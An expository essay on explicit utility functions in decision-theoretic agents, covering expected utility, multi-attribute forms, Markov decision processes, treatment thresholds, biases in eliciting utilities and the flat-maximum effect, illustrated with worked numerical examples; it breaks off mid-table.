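# Explicit utility functions in decision-theoretic agents, and how well they predict behavior

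## What is an explicit utility function, and what should reading it tell us?

A decision-theoretic agent chooses by calculation. It is a program, or sometimes just a formula that an official applies. It has a list of options, a probability for each possible outcome of each option, and a number for how good each outcome would be. For each option, it averages those numbers, weighted by probability, and it chooses the option with the highest average. Decision theorists call the numbers utilities and the rule that assigns them a utility function. The function is explicit when people have written it down so that others can read it.

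Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people judge a gamble by the utility of the money at stake, not the amount. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the same rule from axioms in the 1940s, and in 1954 Leonard Savage extended it to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. Ronald Howard first used the name "decision analysis" for applying this theory in practice in 1966 (Smith and von Winterfeldt, *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, 2004). Engineers have since put utility functions in programs that advise doctors, keep aircraft apart and run spoken conversations.

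Part of the appeal of an explicit utility function is that people can read it to learn the agent's aims. Reading a reward that designers used only to train a system may not reveal that system's aims, because the finished system need not consult the reward when it acts. But even with an explicit utility function, and even when it is short, someone who has read it may still be far from knowing what the agent will do.

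### Expected utility

In symbols, the expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the utility of o.

The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order, because the order alone may not be enough to predict a choice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If walking dry and unburdened scores 10, walking dry with an umbrella scores 5, and getting wet scores 0, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker takes it. If the scores are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the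 walker leaves it at home.

Decision theorists use lotteries to determine how far apart an agent's utilities are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveler who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok scores 0.75 if the traveler is indifferent between a sure trip there and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but once they are fixed, the traveler's preferences between lotteries determine the rest of the scale.

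Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which this procedure works. It concerns a person's preferences among lotteries, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: somebody who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
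- Independence: mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them.

A person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The theorem is a strong result, but it only derives a utility function from existing preferences. People who build an agent write the function first and let a program produce the choices, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that their numbers match anybody's preferences. Decision theorists mostly leave the choice of goals to others. *Decision Theory* (Hansson, 1994) gives the example of a general who wants to win a war. The theorist explains how to go about it and leaves aside whether the general should try. The theorem also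 takes the probabilities as given and provides no common scale for comparing two people's utilities.

Philosophers have a further worry, which is that a person whose choices fit some utility function need not have one in their head. For a programmed agent this worry goes away, since the numbers really are in the program and the program really does compute with them. (What it computes may only approximate the maximum, a complication that comes up below.)

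Some preferences have no utility function. In a puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, a person draws one of 100 tickets. One option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many people prefer the gamble on $2,500. An agent that maximizes expected utility cannot make both choices, whatever numbers its designers enter, because both depend on whether 0.34 · U($2,400) is greater than 0.33 · U($2,500) + 0.01 · U($0). So if the people an agent serves have these preferences, and its utility function scores only sums of money, no adjustment of the numbers will make it choose as they would. There is disagreement about whether the agent should follow these preferences or the people should revise them. Smith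 and von Winterfeldt note that Savage initially made the same pair of choices but talked himself out of them on reflection.

### Several attributes, one number

Most real outcomes are good in some respects and bad in others. Decision analysts call each respect an attribute: cost, delay, risk of death. The simplest way to combine attributes is to add them up:

U(x) = Σ wᵢ · uᵢ(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i, uᵢ is a function that scores that attribute alone from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and wᵢ is its weight. The weights sum to 1. Eliciting them from people takes specific skill and introduces its own errors.

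The additive form is about as readable as a utility function can be, but it is correct only under a demanding condition. Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, gives the test in terms of coin flips. Suppose the two attributes are wealth and air to breathe. The first flip yields either plenty of both or hardly any of either. The second yields either wealth without air or air without wealth. Both flips offer the same chance of wealth and the same chance of air, and the additive form is correct only for somebody who is indifferent between them at every pair of levels. Most people would strongly prefer one flip, because wealth is useless to them without air.

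The wealth-and-air example comes from *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010), which uses it to criticize the simplest additive score, where the exchange rate between the two is fixed. Curving the single-attribute functions helps a little, because it can give the last few breaths a very high value, but no curve can make the value of money depend on whether there is air.

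Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's alternative is the multiplicative form. It needs weaker conditions, which Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, states for three or more attributes. One attribute must be utility independent of the rest, meaning that preferences among gambles on it do not change with the levels of the others. And the trade-off between that attribute and any other one must not depend on the levels of the remaining attributes. The utility function is then either additive or of the form

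1 + k · U(x) = Π (1 + k · kᵢ · uᵢ(xᵢ))

where the kᵢ play the part of weights and k is an interaction constant, which the kᵢ determine. If the kᵢ sum to 1, the function is additive. If they sum to less than 1, k is positive and the attributes are complements, like wealth and air. If they sum to more than 1, k is negative and they are substitutes, so that doing well on one partly makes up for doing badly on another. With two attributes the formula multiplies out to

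U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

Suppose an agent must choose between two options, each scored from 0 to 1 on wealth and on air. The first scores 1.0 on wealth and 0.1 on air, and the second scores 0.5 on both. An additive utility function with equal weights gives the first option 0.55 and the second 0.50. A multiplicative function with k₁ = k₂ = 0.3 gives them 0.37 and 0.40. Both functions treat wealth and air as equally important, but an agent with the additive function chooses the first option and an agent with the multiplicative function chooses the second.

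The multiplicative form requires no more questions than the additive one, and Keeney adds that either can be a good approximation when its conditions fail slightly. Keeney also describes an early test of a function of this family. Yntema and Klem assessed how twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of a landing from cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They then compared each pilot's choices in forty pairs of situations with the choices that the pilot's function implied, and found the match satisfactory. This is evidence that a function can predict the choices of the person it came from, but it doesn't show that someone who reads the function can predict a program that maximizes it, which gets harder as the number of decisions grows.

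### Graphs and sequences of decisions

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, with nodes for the decisions, the uncertain events and the utility. An arrow into an event shows what its probability depends on, an arrow into a decision shows what the agent will know when it decides, and arrows into the utility node show what the utility function scores. To solve the diagram, a program works backward from the last decision. At each decision, it picks the best option given what the agent will know by then, averaging over what the agent won't know. The utility function occupies one node, and the rest of the graph holds facts and guesses about the world.

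When decisions repeat, a Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function R that scores each step. Costs are negative rewards. A solution is a policy, a full rule saying which action to take in every state, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards. Richard Bellman's equation characterizes it:

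V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next, assuming the agent takes the best action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. It can equal 1 when the process is sure to end.

R and V are easy to confuse, and the difference between them is much of what makes a reward function hard to read. People write R, but the agent acts on V, which nobody wrote and which depends on every state the agent might reach later. Suppose a delivery robot receives a penalty of 2 for using a short corridor, 4 for using a long one, and a further 30 for getting stuck in the short one. If the chance of getting stuck is 0.1, the short corridor's average penalty is 5, so the robot takes the long one. If the chance is 0.05, the average penalty is 3.5 and the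 robot takes the short one, even though the designers' penalties are the same.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see which state it is in. It chooses actions based on a probability distribution over states, which it updates after each observation.

### Treat or wait

Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who has a 0.2 probability of being ill. Death has a utility of 0, and full health without treatment has a utility of 1.

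| | Sick (0.2) | Well (0.8) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Wait | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The agent treats. To find the probability p at which it would switch, set the two expected utilities equal:

0.90p + 0.95(1 − p) = 0.30p + 1.00(1 − p)

Collecting terms gives 0.60p = 0.05(1 − p). The 0.60 is the benefit B of treating a sick patient, and the 0.05 is the harm H of treating a well one. Solving for p yields the formula that Pauker and Kassirer introduced to medicine in 1975, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, present it:

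threshold = 1 / (1 + B/H) = 1 / (1 + 12) ≈ 0.077

The agent treats because 0.2 is well above 0.077. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so very different sets of four utilities can produce the same behavior. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* concludes that an analyst can skip the four utilities and work with the threshold alone.

Now lower the utility of "well, treated" from 0.95 to 0.80. H rises to 0.20, B/H falls to 3 and the threshold becomes 0.25. The agent waits. (At 0.80 a healthy person comes out of treatment worse off than a sick one, which would be odd for a mild drug but less odd for an operation that turned out to be unnecessary.)

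So changing one number in the utility function can reverse the decision, but so can changing something outside it. In each row below, one thing differs from the original problem.

| Change | Expected utilities | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | treat 0.94, wait 0.86 | treat |
| "Well, treated" scores 0.80 | treat 0.82, wait 0.86 | wait |
| Probability of disease is 0.05 | treat 0.948, wait 0.965 | wait |
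| A perfect test is available at a cost of 0.01 | test 0.97, treat 0.94, wait 0.86 | test, then treat only the sick |
| The solver considers only the likeliest state, "well" | treat 0.95, wait 1.00 | wait |

The last row stands for the many shortcuts that programs use when exact calculation is too slow. Keeney divides decision analysis into four steps: structuring the problem, quantifying the uncertainties, quantifying the preferences and evaluating the alternatives. An agent's behavior depends on all four steps, but only the third produces the utility function.

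The function alone supports a weaker kind of prediction. Anyone who reads the four numbers can see that making treatment worse for healthy people can only make the agent more reluctant to treat, whatever the probability of disease. But they can't tell from the numbers alone whether the agent will treat.

### Three causes of surprise

Suppose that an agent does something its authors did not expect. There are three possible explanations, and they call for different repairs.

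A specification error is a difference between the utility function as written and what the people concerned want. Suppose the analyst enters 0.95 for "well, treated" when the patient, if asked carefully, would have said 0.80. The agent then treats a patient who would rather wait. Correcting the number fixes the error.

An unforeseen optimum is behavior that maximizes the stated utility but that the people who specified it did not expect. If doctor and patient both endorse each of the original four numbers, the agent will treat at a probability of 0.08, when 92 out of 100 such patients are healthy. A doctor who saw nothing alarming when reading the numbers one at a time might well find this alarming, although it follows from them by two lines of algebra. The doctor may come to accept it or may decide that one of the numbers was wrong.

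A model or solver error makes an agent depart from its stated utility because its beliefs are wrong, an option is missing, or the calculation is only approximate. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a subtle example. For some conditions, such as recurrent blood clots, the event that defines the disease is also the one treatment is meant to prevent. An analyst who follows the standard model can then count the risk of a clot twice, first as the probability of disease and again as part of the harm it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug prevents 80% of recurrences but causes an equally serious harm in 2% of those who take it, and that a patient's risk of recurrence is 10%. If the risk is counted once, treatment becomes worthwhile at a risk of 0.02/0.8, or 2.5%, so the agent should treat. If it is counted twice, the threshold rises to 0.02/(0.8 × 0.1), or 25%, and the agent waits.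 The error is in the model, so rethinking the agent's values would not fix it.

The first step is to calculate whether the behavior maximizes the stated utility when the probabilities and options are correct. If it doesn't, the fault lies in the model or the solver. If it does, the next step is to ask whether the people concerned would have corrected any entry on a careful reading, without having seen the behavior. If so, the problem is a specification error. If not, it is an unforeseen optimum. The distinction between these last two is not always sharp, because people sometimes find out what they want by seeing what a number leads to.

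This suggests testing any agent with an explicit utility function by asking whether someone who read the function could have predicted what the optimizer would do. The prediction must come beforehand, because almost any optimum looks reasonable once somebody has explained it. The result also depends on what else the reader knows. In the treat-or-wait problem, the four utilities alone are not enough to predict the choice. A reader who also has the probability of disease, the list of options and an assurance that the solver is exact can calculate it by hand.

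## Where do the numbers come from, and how do they go wrong?

Someone has to supply the utility of 0.95 that the treat-or-wait agent assigns to a healthy patient on treatment. Decision analysts get such numbers by questioning people, a process they call elicitation, and they have several standard procedures for it. Procedures that should give the same number often don't, so an agent's choices can depend on how the analyst asked the question.

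### Standard gamble and time trade-off

The standard gamble turns von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries into an interview. The interviewer sets death at 0 and full health at 1, then offers a patient two options. One is a normal lifespan with the treatment's side effects, for certain. The other is a gamble with probability p of full health and 1 − p of immediate death. Suppose the patient takes the gamble at p = 0.99 and refuses it at p = 0.80. The interviewer narrows the gap until the patient can't choose, say at p = 0.95. The two options then have the same expected utility:

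U(side effects) = 0.95 · 1 + 0.05 · 0 = 0.95

The builders of Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph-node diseases, also put questions about chances of death to an expert.

In the early 1970s, George Torrance and colleagues introduced the time trade-off, which replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. The interviewer asks how many years in full health would be just as good as ten years with, say, chronic pain. If the patient answers seven, life with the pain has a utility of 7/10, or 0.70. The division assumes that every year counts equally. If the patient discounts later years at 5% a year, the seven years count as 5.79 and the ten as 7.72, so the utility is 5.79/7.72, or 0.75.

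A patient's feelings about risk affect the result of a standard gamble, and their feelings about time affect the result of a time trade-off. Health economists usually get higher utilities from the gamble. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* (1982) warned doctors that different methods can give inconsistent results even within a single clinical context.

### The same gamble, asked differently

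Inconsistencies appear even when every question is about gambles. Such a question involves a sure outcome S, a probability p, a better prize G and a worse prize L, and the answer should satisfy

U(S) = p · U(G) + (1 − p) · U(L)

A typical question compares a sure amount S with a gamble that pays the better of two amounts with probability p and the worse one otherwise. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, point out that an analyst can fix any three of these four quantities and ask for the fourth. Asking for S is the certainty equivalence method, and asking for p is the probability equivalence method, which includes the standard gamble. Suppose a client says that a 50-50 chance of $1,000 or nothing is as good as a sure $400. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $1,000 has a utility of 1, then $400 has a utility of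 0.5. If the analyst then asks what chance of $1,000 would be as good as a sure $400, the client should say 0.5 again. If the client says 0.6, the two methods have given $400 different utilities.

Hershey and colleagues took 28 utility functions for money from five earlier studies and re-sorted them by the method used to obtain them. Each function had a part below the person's target, where outcomes felt like losses, and a part above it.

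| | Certainty equivalence | Probability equivalence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-seeking below the target | 16 of 17 | 2 of 11 |
| Risk-averse above the target | 13 of 17 | 3 of 11 |

The studies used different people as well as different questions, so the table can't isolate the effect of the method. Hershey and colleagues also ran their own experiments. The published version of the work, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), concludes that certainty equivalence generally makes people look more risk-seeking, though in the table this holds only below the target. The paper also reports that answers shift with several things that shouldn't matter in expected utility theory: the sizes of the probabilities and prizes, whether gains and losses appear in the same gamble, whether the person takes on a risk or gets rid of one, and the story around the choice.

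*Bias in Utility Assessments* (1989) found that the size and direction of the bias in people's answers depend on the probability and on how far apart the prizes are, and that showing people an explicit starting number can reverse the bias. An analyst therefore can't correct for it by subtracting a constant from every answer.

### Swing weighting

The weights in an additive utility function raise another difficulty because each one depends on the range of its attribute. In swing weighting, the analyst deals with this by asking about the range directly. The cars below come from an experiment in Monat (2009), *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, but the points are invented.

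The client first imagines a car with the worst level of every attribute. The analyst asks which attribute the client would most like to raise to its best level, and gives that swing from worst to best 100 points. The client then rates the other swings against it, and the analyst divides each score by the total.

| Attribute | Worst to best | Points | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance (0–10) | 5 to 8 | 100 | 0.40 |
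| Style (0–10) | 4 to 7 | 80 | 0.32 |
| Miles per gallon | 22 to 26 | 50 | 0.20 |
| Price | $23,100 to $22,900 | 20 | 0.08 |

Price has a weight of only 0.08 because $200 is a small difference, not because the client cares little about money. If a $31,000 car joined the list and the other ranges stayed the same, prices would span $8,100. If every dollar matters equally to the client, the points for price should then rise from 20 to 810 and its weight from 0.08 to 0.78.

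People don't adjust nearly this much. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The effect of attribute ranges on weights in multiattribute utility measurements*, varied the ranges and compared the change in people's weights with the change the theory requires. The weights changed too little under both methods, though a regression procedure did better than asking directly for ratios. On their index, where 1 is full adjustment and 0 is none, Monat's review reports results from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, although elsewhere it describes the typical adjustment as about half of what it should be.

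The wording of the question has a large effect on range sensitivity. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments in which Fischer compared three methods of eliciting weights. According to Monat, direct ratings of importance scored 0.12 on the range sensitivity index and swing weights scored 0.62. Trade-off questions, which ask how much of one attribute a person would give up for a stated gain in another, scored between 0.63 and 0.78.

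More charitably, people may be answering a different question. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that their subjects already had a plausible range in mind and saw no reason to change a weight because of a fairly spurious change in the options. Someone who says that price matters most when buying a car is probably thinking of car prices in general. That answer becomes misleading when an analyst puts it into a formula whose price scale covers only $200. Monat works through such a case, with a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 on each of three other attributes. The cheapest car scores 7.0 and the most expensive scores 3.0, although the latter costs only $200 more and is better on every other attribute.

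Monat's remedy is to keep importance weights but widen the scale, so that it runs from a price the client considers terrible to one they consider excellent. In the car experiment, all 42 participants' answers then favored the best car, against 41 of 42 with swing weights. The methods differed more over the cheapest and middle cars. Swing weights led six participants to rank the cheapest car above the middle one, which Monat counts as an error. But the cheapest car was $100 cheaper and only slightly worse, so those six weren't obviously wrong. Von Nitzsch and Weber had also tried weights based on an "intuitive range" and found them no better. Monat replies that they never asked people for the ends of that range.

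### Splitting an attribute

Weights can also change with how finely the analyst divides objectives into attributes. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the same three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. People gave an objective significantly more weight when it was described in more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less with those that inferred weights from judgments of whole options.

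*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that splitting bias occurs because people start from equal weights and don't move far enough away from them. Suppose a person's real weights are 0.5 for cost, 0.3 for reliability and 0.2 for the environment, but the person moves only halfway from equal weights to these. With three attributes, the environment starts at 0.33 and ends at 0.27. If the analyst splits it into air and water, each with a real weight of 0.1, each starts at 0.25 and ends at 0.175, for a total of 0.35, even though the person's values haven't changed.

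Five published experiments had looked for the splitting bias before *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018), and all five found it. Some participants showed it even after being told to avoid it. Most of the experiments used students and hypothetical decisions, so Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 real environmental and energy projects. They found that the structure of the list can substantially influence the weights there too, but they found no evidence that people tend to give all objectives equal weight. This second finding is a problem for the explanation above unless real participants adjust much more than halfway.

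### Attributes nobody listed

All of these errors concern attributes already on the list. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) tested whether people can produce the list. Participants wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. They then ticked the relevant items on a master list of about 30 and marked which of those matched something they had written. In the third study, participants were actually choosing a summer internship and had a week to think about it.

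| Decision | Participants | Relevant objectives they had listed | Relevant objectives they had missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business school | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school, ranked a week later | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The missed objectives mattered to the participants. In the first study 71% of participants had missed at least one of their own top five, and in the second 35% had missed the one they ranked first. The internship students rated the objectives they had listed at 7.4 out of 9 on average and the ones they had missed at 6.8. They rated a bogus objective that the researchers slipped in at only 2.9, which suggests they weren't just ticking boxes to look thorough.

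Executives did no better at listing objectives. Keeney interviewed twelve leaders of Seagate Software, a company newly formed from about a dozen others, for about an hour each, prompting them for objectives. Their combined list had 39 objectives, and the group agreed that it represented what the company wanted, but the average executive had mentioned 14.

These figures probably overstate how much would be missing from a utility function, because Bond and colleagues counted means as well as ends. A utility function that included both "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers" might count one benefit twice. Bond and colleagues also have no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions.

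Leaving out an attribute has an effect that weighting it poorly does not. Suppose a program chooses between two bus routes, each scored from 0 to 1 on speed, economy and quiet.

| | Speed | Economy | Quiet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Route B | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

With weights of 0.5 on speed, 0.3 on economy and 0.2 on quiet, route B wins by 0.75 to 0.60. If the analyst badly underrates quiet and uses 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, route B still wins, by 0.72 to 0.70. But if the analyst doesn't think to include quiet, route A wins for every pair of positive weights on speed and economy, so an analyst who checks the result by varying the weights will conclude that the choice of route A is robust.

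Both mistakes are specification errors. A resident who reads the utility function carefully may notice that 0.05 is too low, but an omitted attribute has no entry to check. Participants in Bond and colleagues' studies recognized what they had missed only when someone showed it to them.

### Measuring preferences or making them

Talking about "error", as this section has so far, assumes that people have a true utility which the interview fails to record. Some psychologists doubt this. Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1991 that people have settled values only for questions they have met often enough to think through. They have to work out answers to unfamiliar questions on the spot from more basic values, and the wording influences how they do it. Paul Slovic drew a similar conclusion in "The Construction of Preference" (1995) from two decades of research on preference reversals. Many people who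 choose a gamble with a likely but modest prize over one with an unlikely but large prize nevertheless put a higher price on the second. An agent built from their choices would therefore pick a different gamble for them than an agent built from their prices.

Decision analysts have conceded much of this. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, write that utility functions are in many ways more "constructed" than "elicited", but they don't conclude that any number will do. They report that most analysts get weights from a simple method such as swing weighting and then check them with a few trade-off questions. In the car example, the client gave style 80 points and performance 100, which implies that raising style from 4 to 7 is worth 2.4 points of performance. The analyst can check this by asking whether a car with performance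 7.4 and style 4 is as good as one with performance 5 and style 7. If the client says no, the client has to decide which number or numbers to change.

Some evidence suggests that careful questioning gives repeatable answers. In *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error*, people assessed air pollution policies by their cost and by the illness and deaths that would remain, and their direct assessments were quite stable over two weeks. This supports the analysts' case but can't settle the dispute, because people who construct their answers the same way each time will also be consistent. If the interview does help create the preference, then "what the people concerned want" depends partly on the procedure, and anyone judging whether a utility function is correct needs to know which questions produced it.

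### Correcting the answers or changing the questions

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001 that analysts should correct the answers afterwards. They drew on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose between gambles. A patient in a standard gamble tends to treat the sure option as the starting point and death as a loss from it. Losses loom larger than gains, and small probabilities loom larger than they should, so the patient demands a very high p, and the resulting utility is too high. The corrected utility is

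U = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + 2.25 · w⁻(1 − p)]

where w⁺ and w⁻ convert stated probabilities of gains and losses into the influence they have on people's choices, and 2.25 is the extra force of a loss.

The correction can be large. Suppose that the treat-or-wait utilities all came from standard gambles. Correcting them with Tversky and Kahneman's usual figures changes 0.95 to 0.76, 0.90 to 0.65 and 0.30 to 0.19. Treating then has an expected utility of 0.74 and waiting has 0.84, so the agent switches from treating to waiting even though the interview answers haven't changed.

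In the experiment that accompanied the proposal, the correction removed the discrepancy between the probability-equivalence and certainty-equivalence methods. It was recommended for cases where the analyst cannot go back and resolve the inconsistencies with the client. However, the 2.25 is a median from 25 students choosing between gambles for money, and a patient facing a risk of death may be quite different. A patient might also insist that their reluctance to gamble with their life is a preference the agent should respect, not a bias.

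Changing the questions avoids these assumptions. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) tested several prompts for getting people to list more objectives. Naming categories of objectives, or telling people that they had missed important ones and challenging them to do better, produced more objectives of the same quality. Giving examples helped less. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt see little harm in a long list, because the client can give an item zero weight, but the splitting experiments are a reason to doubt that people will do so. Other methods, such as minimax-regret elicitation, require less precise answers and choose an option that is tolerable across a range of utilities.

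Weights can depend on which attribute the analyst uses as the reference in trade-off questions, where every other attribute is compared with it. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people weight three attributes of an apartment, with the most important attribute as the reference, then the least important, then both. The choice of reference significantly changed the weights, and using both reduced the bias. Sun and colleagues also note that restructuring a task has reduced anchoring more reliably than warning people about it. Nobody knows the participants' true weights, so methods are judged here by whether their answers are consistent.

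## When do errors in the weights make little difference?

Elicited weights can be badly wrong without doing much harm. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function often picks an option nearly as good as the best one. Decision analysts call this a flat maximum. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) wrote in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* that these analysts, whose work includes eliciting weights, had rediscovered it "with dismay" perhaps a dozen times. But the result depends on conditions that many real decisions don't meet.

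### The flat maximum

In the treat-or-wait problem, changing the utility of "well, treated" from 0.95 to 0.80 raised the treatment threshold from 0.077 to 0.25. Suppose that 0.95 is correct and an analyst enters 0.80. Patients below 0.077 or above 0.25 get the right decision anyway. A patient in between waits when they should have had treatment, and loses

(B + H)(p − t*)

where p is the patient's probability of disease, t* is the correct threshold, and B and H are 0.60 and 0.05, as before. At p = 0.2 the loss is 0.08, but at p = 0.08 it is only 0.002. If patients' probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the average loss over all of them is

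½(B + H)(t − t*)²

where t is the threshold the agent uses. This comes to about 0.010, when the best possible average utility is 0.927. The error is squared because doubling the gap between the thresholds doubles the number of patients affected and also doubles the average loss to each. Halving the gap quarters the loss, to about 0.0024.

Von Winterfeldt and Edwards derived the same formula for a person who has to say which of two objects is brighter. If a right answer earns one cent and a wrong answer earns nothing, the person should choose the answer with a probability above 1/2. Using any cutoff between 1/4 and 3/4 instead lowers expected earnings by at most about 8%, and even drawing a new cutoff at random on every trial lowers them by no more than 12%.

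The same thing happens with any choice along a smooth scale, such as a dose or a speed. At the top of a smooth curve the slope is zero, so for a small error e

U(x* + e) ≈ U(x*) − ½ce²

where x* is the best choice and c measures how sharply the curve bends. A small error in a weight usually shifts the choice roughly in proportion, so the loss grows with the square of the weight error as well.

Von Winterfeldt and Edwards also analyzed a yes-no task in which a listener has to say whether a burst of noise contains a tone. The listener says yes when the sound is tone-like enough to pass a cutoff. They report that misplacing the cutoff by one standard deviation of the noise lowers expected earnings by about 10% or less, whatever the strength of the tone.

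Whether a 10% loss is small depends on the comparison. For a tone one standard deviation above the noise, the best cutoff gives 69% correct answers, and a cutoff one standard deviation away from the best gives 62%. Tossing a coin gives 50%, so the worse cutoff loses more than a third of the accuracy gained by listening. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards add that a small percentage of a very large stake is still a lot of money.

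A small loss also doesn't mean a small change in behavior. This worried von Winterfeldt and Edwards, because experimenters used payoffs to control what their subjects did. They calculated that a listener's cutoff can vary enough to make their hearing seem 30% less sensitive than it is, while reducing their earnings by less than 10%. Someone who knows the payoffs exactly may therefore still be unable to predict where a listener will set the cutoff. A program that maximizes exactly will find the maximum however flat the function is around it, but a program that only approximates the maximum may stop some distance from it.

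### Equal weights

Psychologists found something similar when they used weighted sums to predict outcomes for people. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) summarizes comparisons that Dawes and Corrigan published in 1974. They put all the variables on a common scale and gave each one a weight with the correct sign but a random size. They built 10,000 such formulas for each dataset and also tried equal weights. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome.

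| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases | Optimal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois graduate students, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
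| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

The optimal weights have an unfair advantage because they were fitted to the same cases they predict. When regression weights were tested on new cases, equal weights beat them for both groups of students, partly because small samples give unstable weights. Dawes says that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per variable before it does better than equal weights, and the Illinois data had 90 students and ten variables. With 861 patients and eleven variables, regression predicted much better than equal weights.

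Dawes attributes the success of equal and random weights to a flat maximum, meaning that accuracy changes little near the best weights. Dawes's earlier paper, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), calculates the error for a single variable. If the variable's correlation with the outcome is r, and the forecaster's estimate of r is off by c, the mean squared error of the predictions is 1 − r² + c². With r = 0.71, an estimate that is off by 0.3 raises the error only from 0.50 to 0.59.

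Several psychologists concluded that analysts could stop eliciting weights. Howard Wainer's 1976 paper on the subject had the subtitle "It don't make no nevermind".

### When one attribute comes at the expense of another

The advice to use equal weights came from prediction, where the variables tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that one formula scores options by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y have the same spread and a correlation of r. The correlation between the two sets of scores is

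(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

When the two attributes correlate at r = 0.5, the two formulas' scores correlate at 0.93, so it hardly matters which formula is right. The correlation between the scores falls to 0.80 at r = 0 and to zero at r = −0.8, where an option's score on one formula doesn't help predict its score on the other.

McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that real decisions are usually of this last kind. One reason is that good things often have to be traded for each other, as when a faster way to work costs more. The other reason applies even if, in the full list of options, those that do well on one attribute tend to do well on the others. An option is dominated if another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. No sensible agent picks a dominated option, so the decision is among the rest, where any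 option that beats another on one attribute must do worse than it on some other attribute.

Suppose an agent has to choose one of five apartments, scored from 0 to 1 on space and location.

| | Space | Location | Utility at 0.6/0.4 | Utility at 0.4/0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
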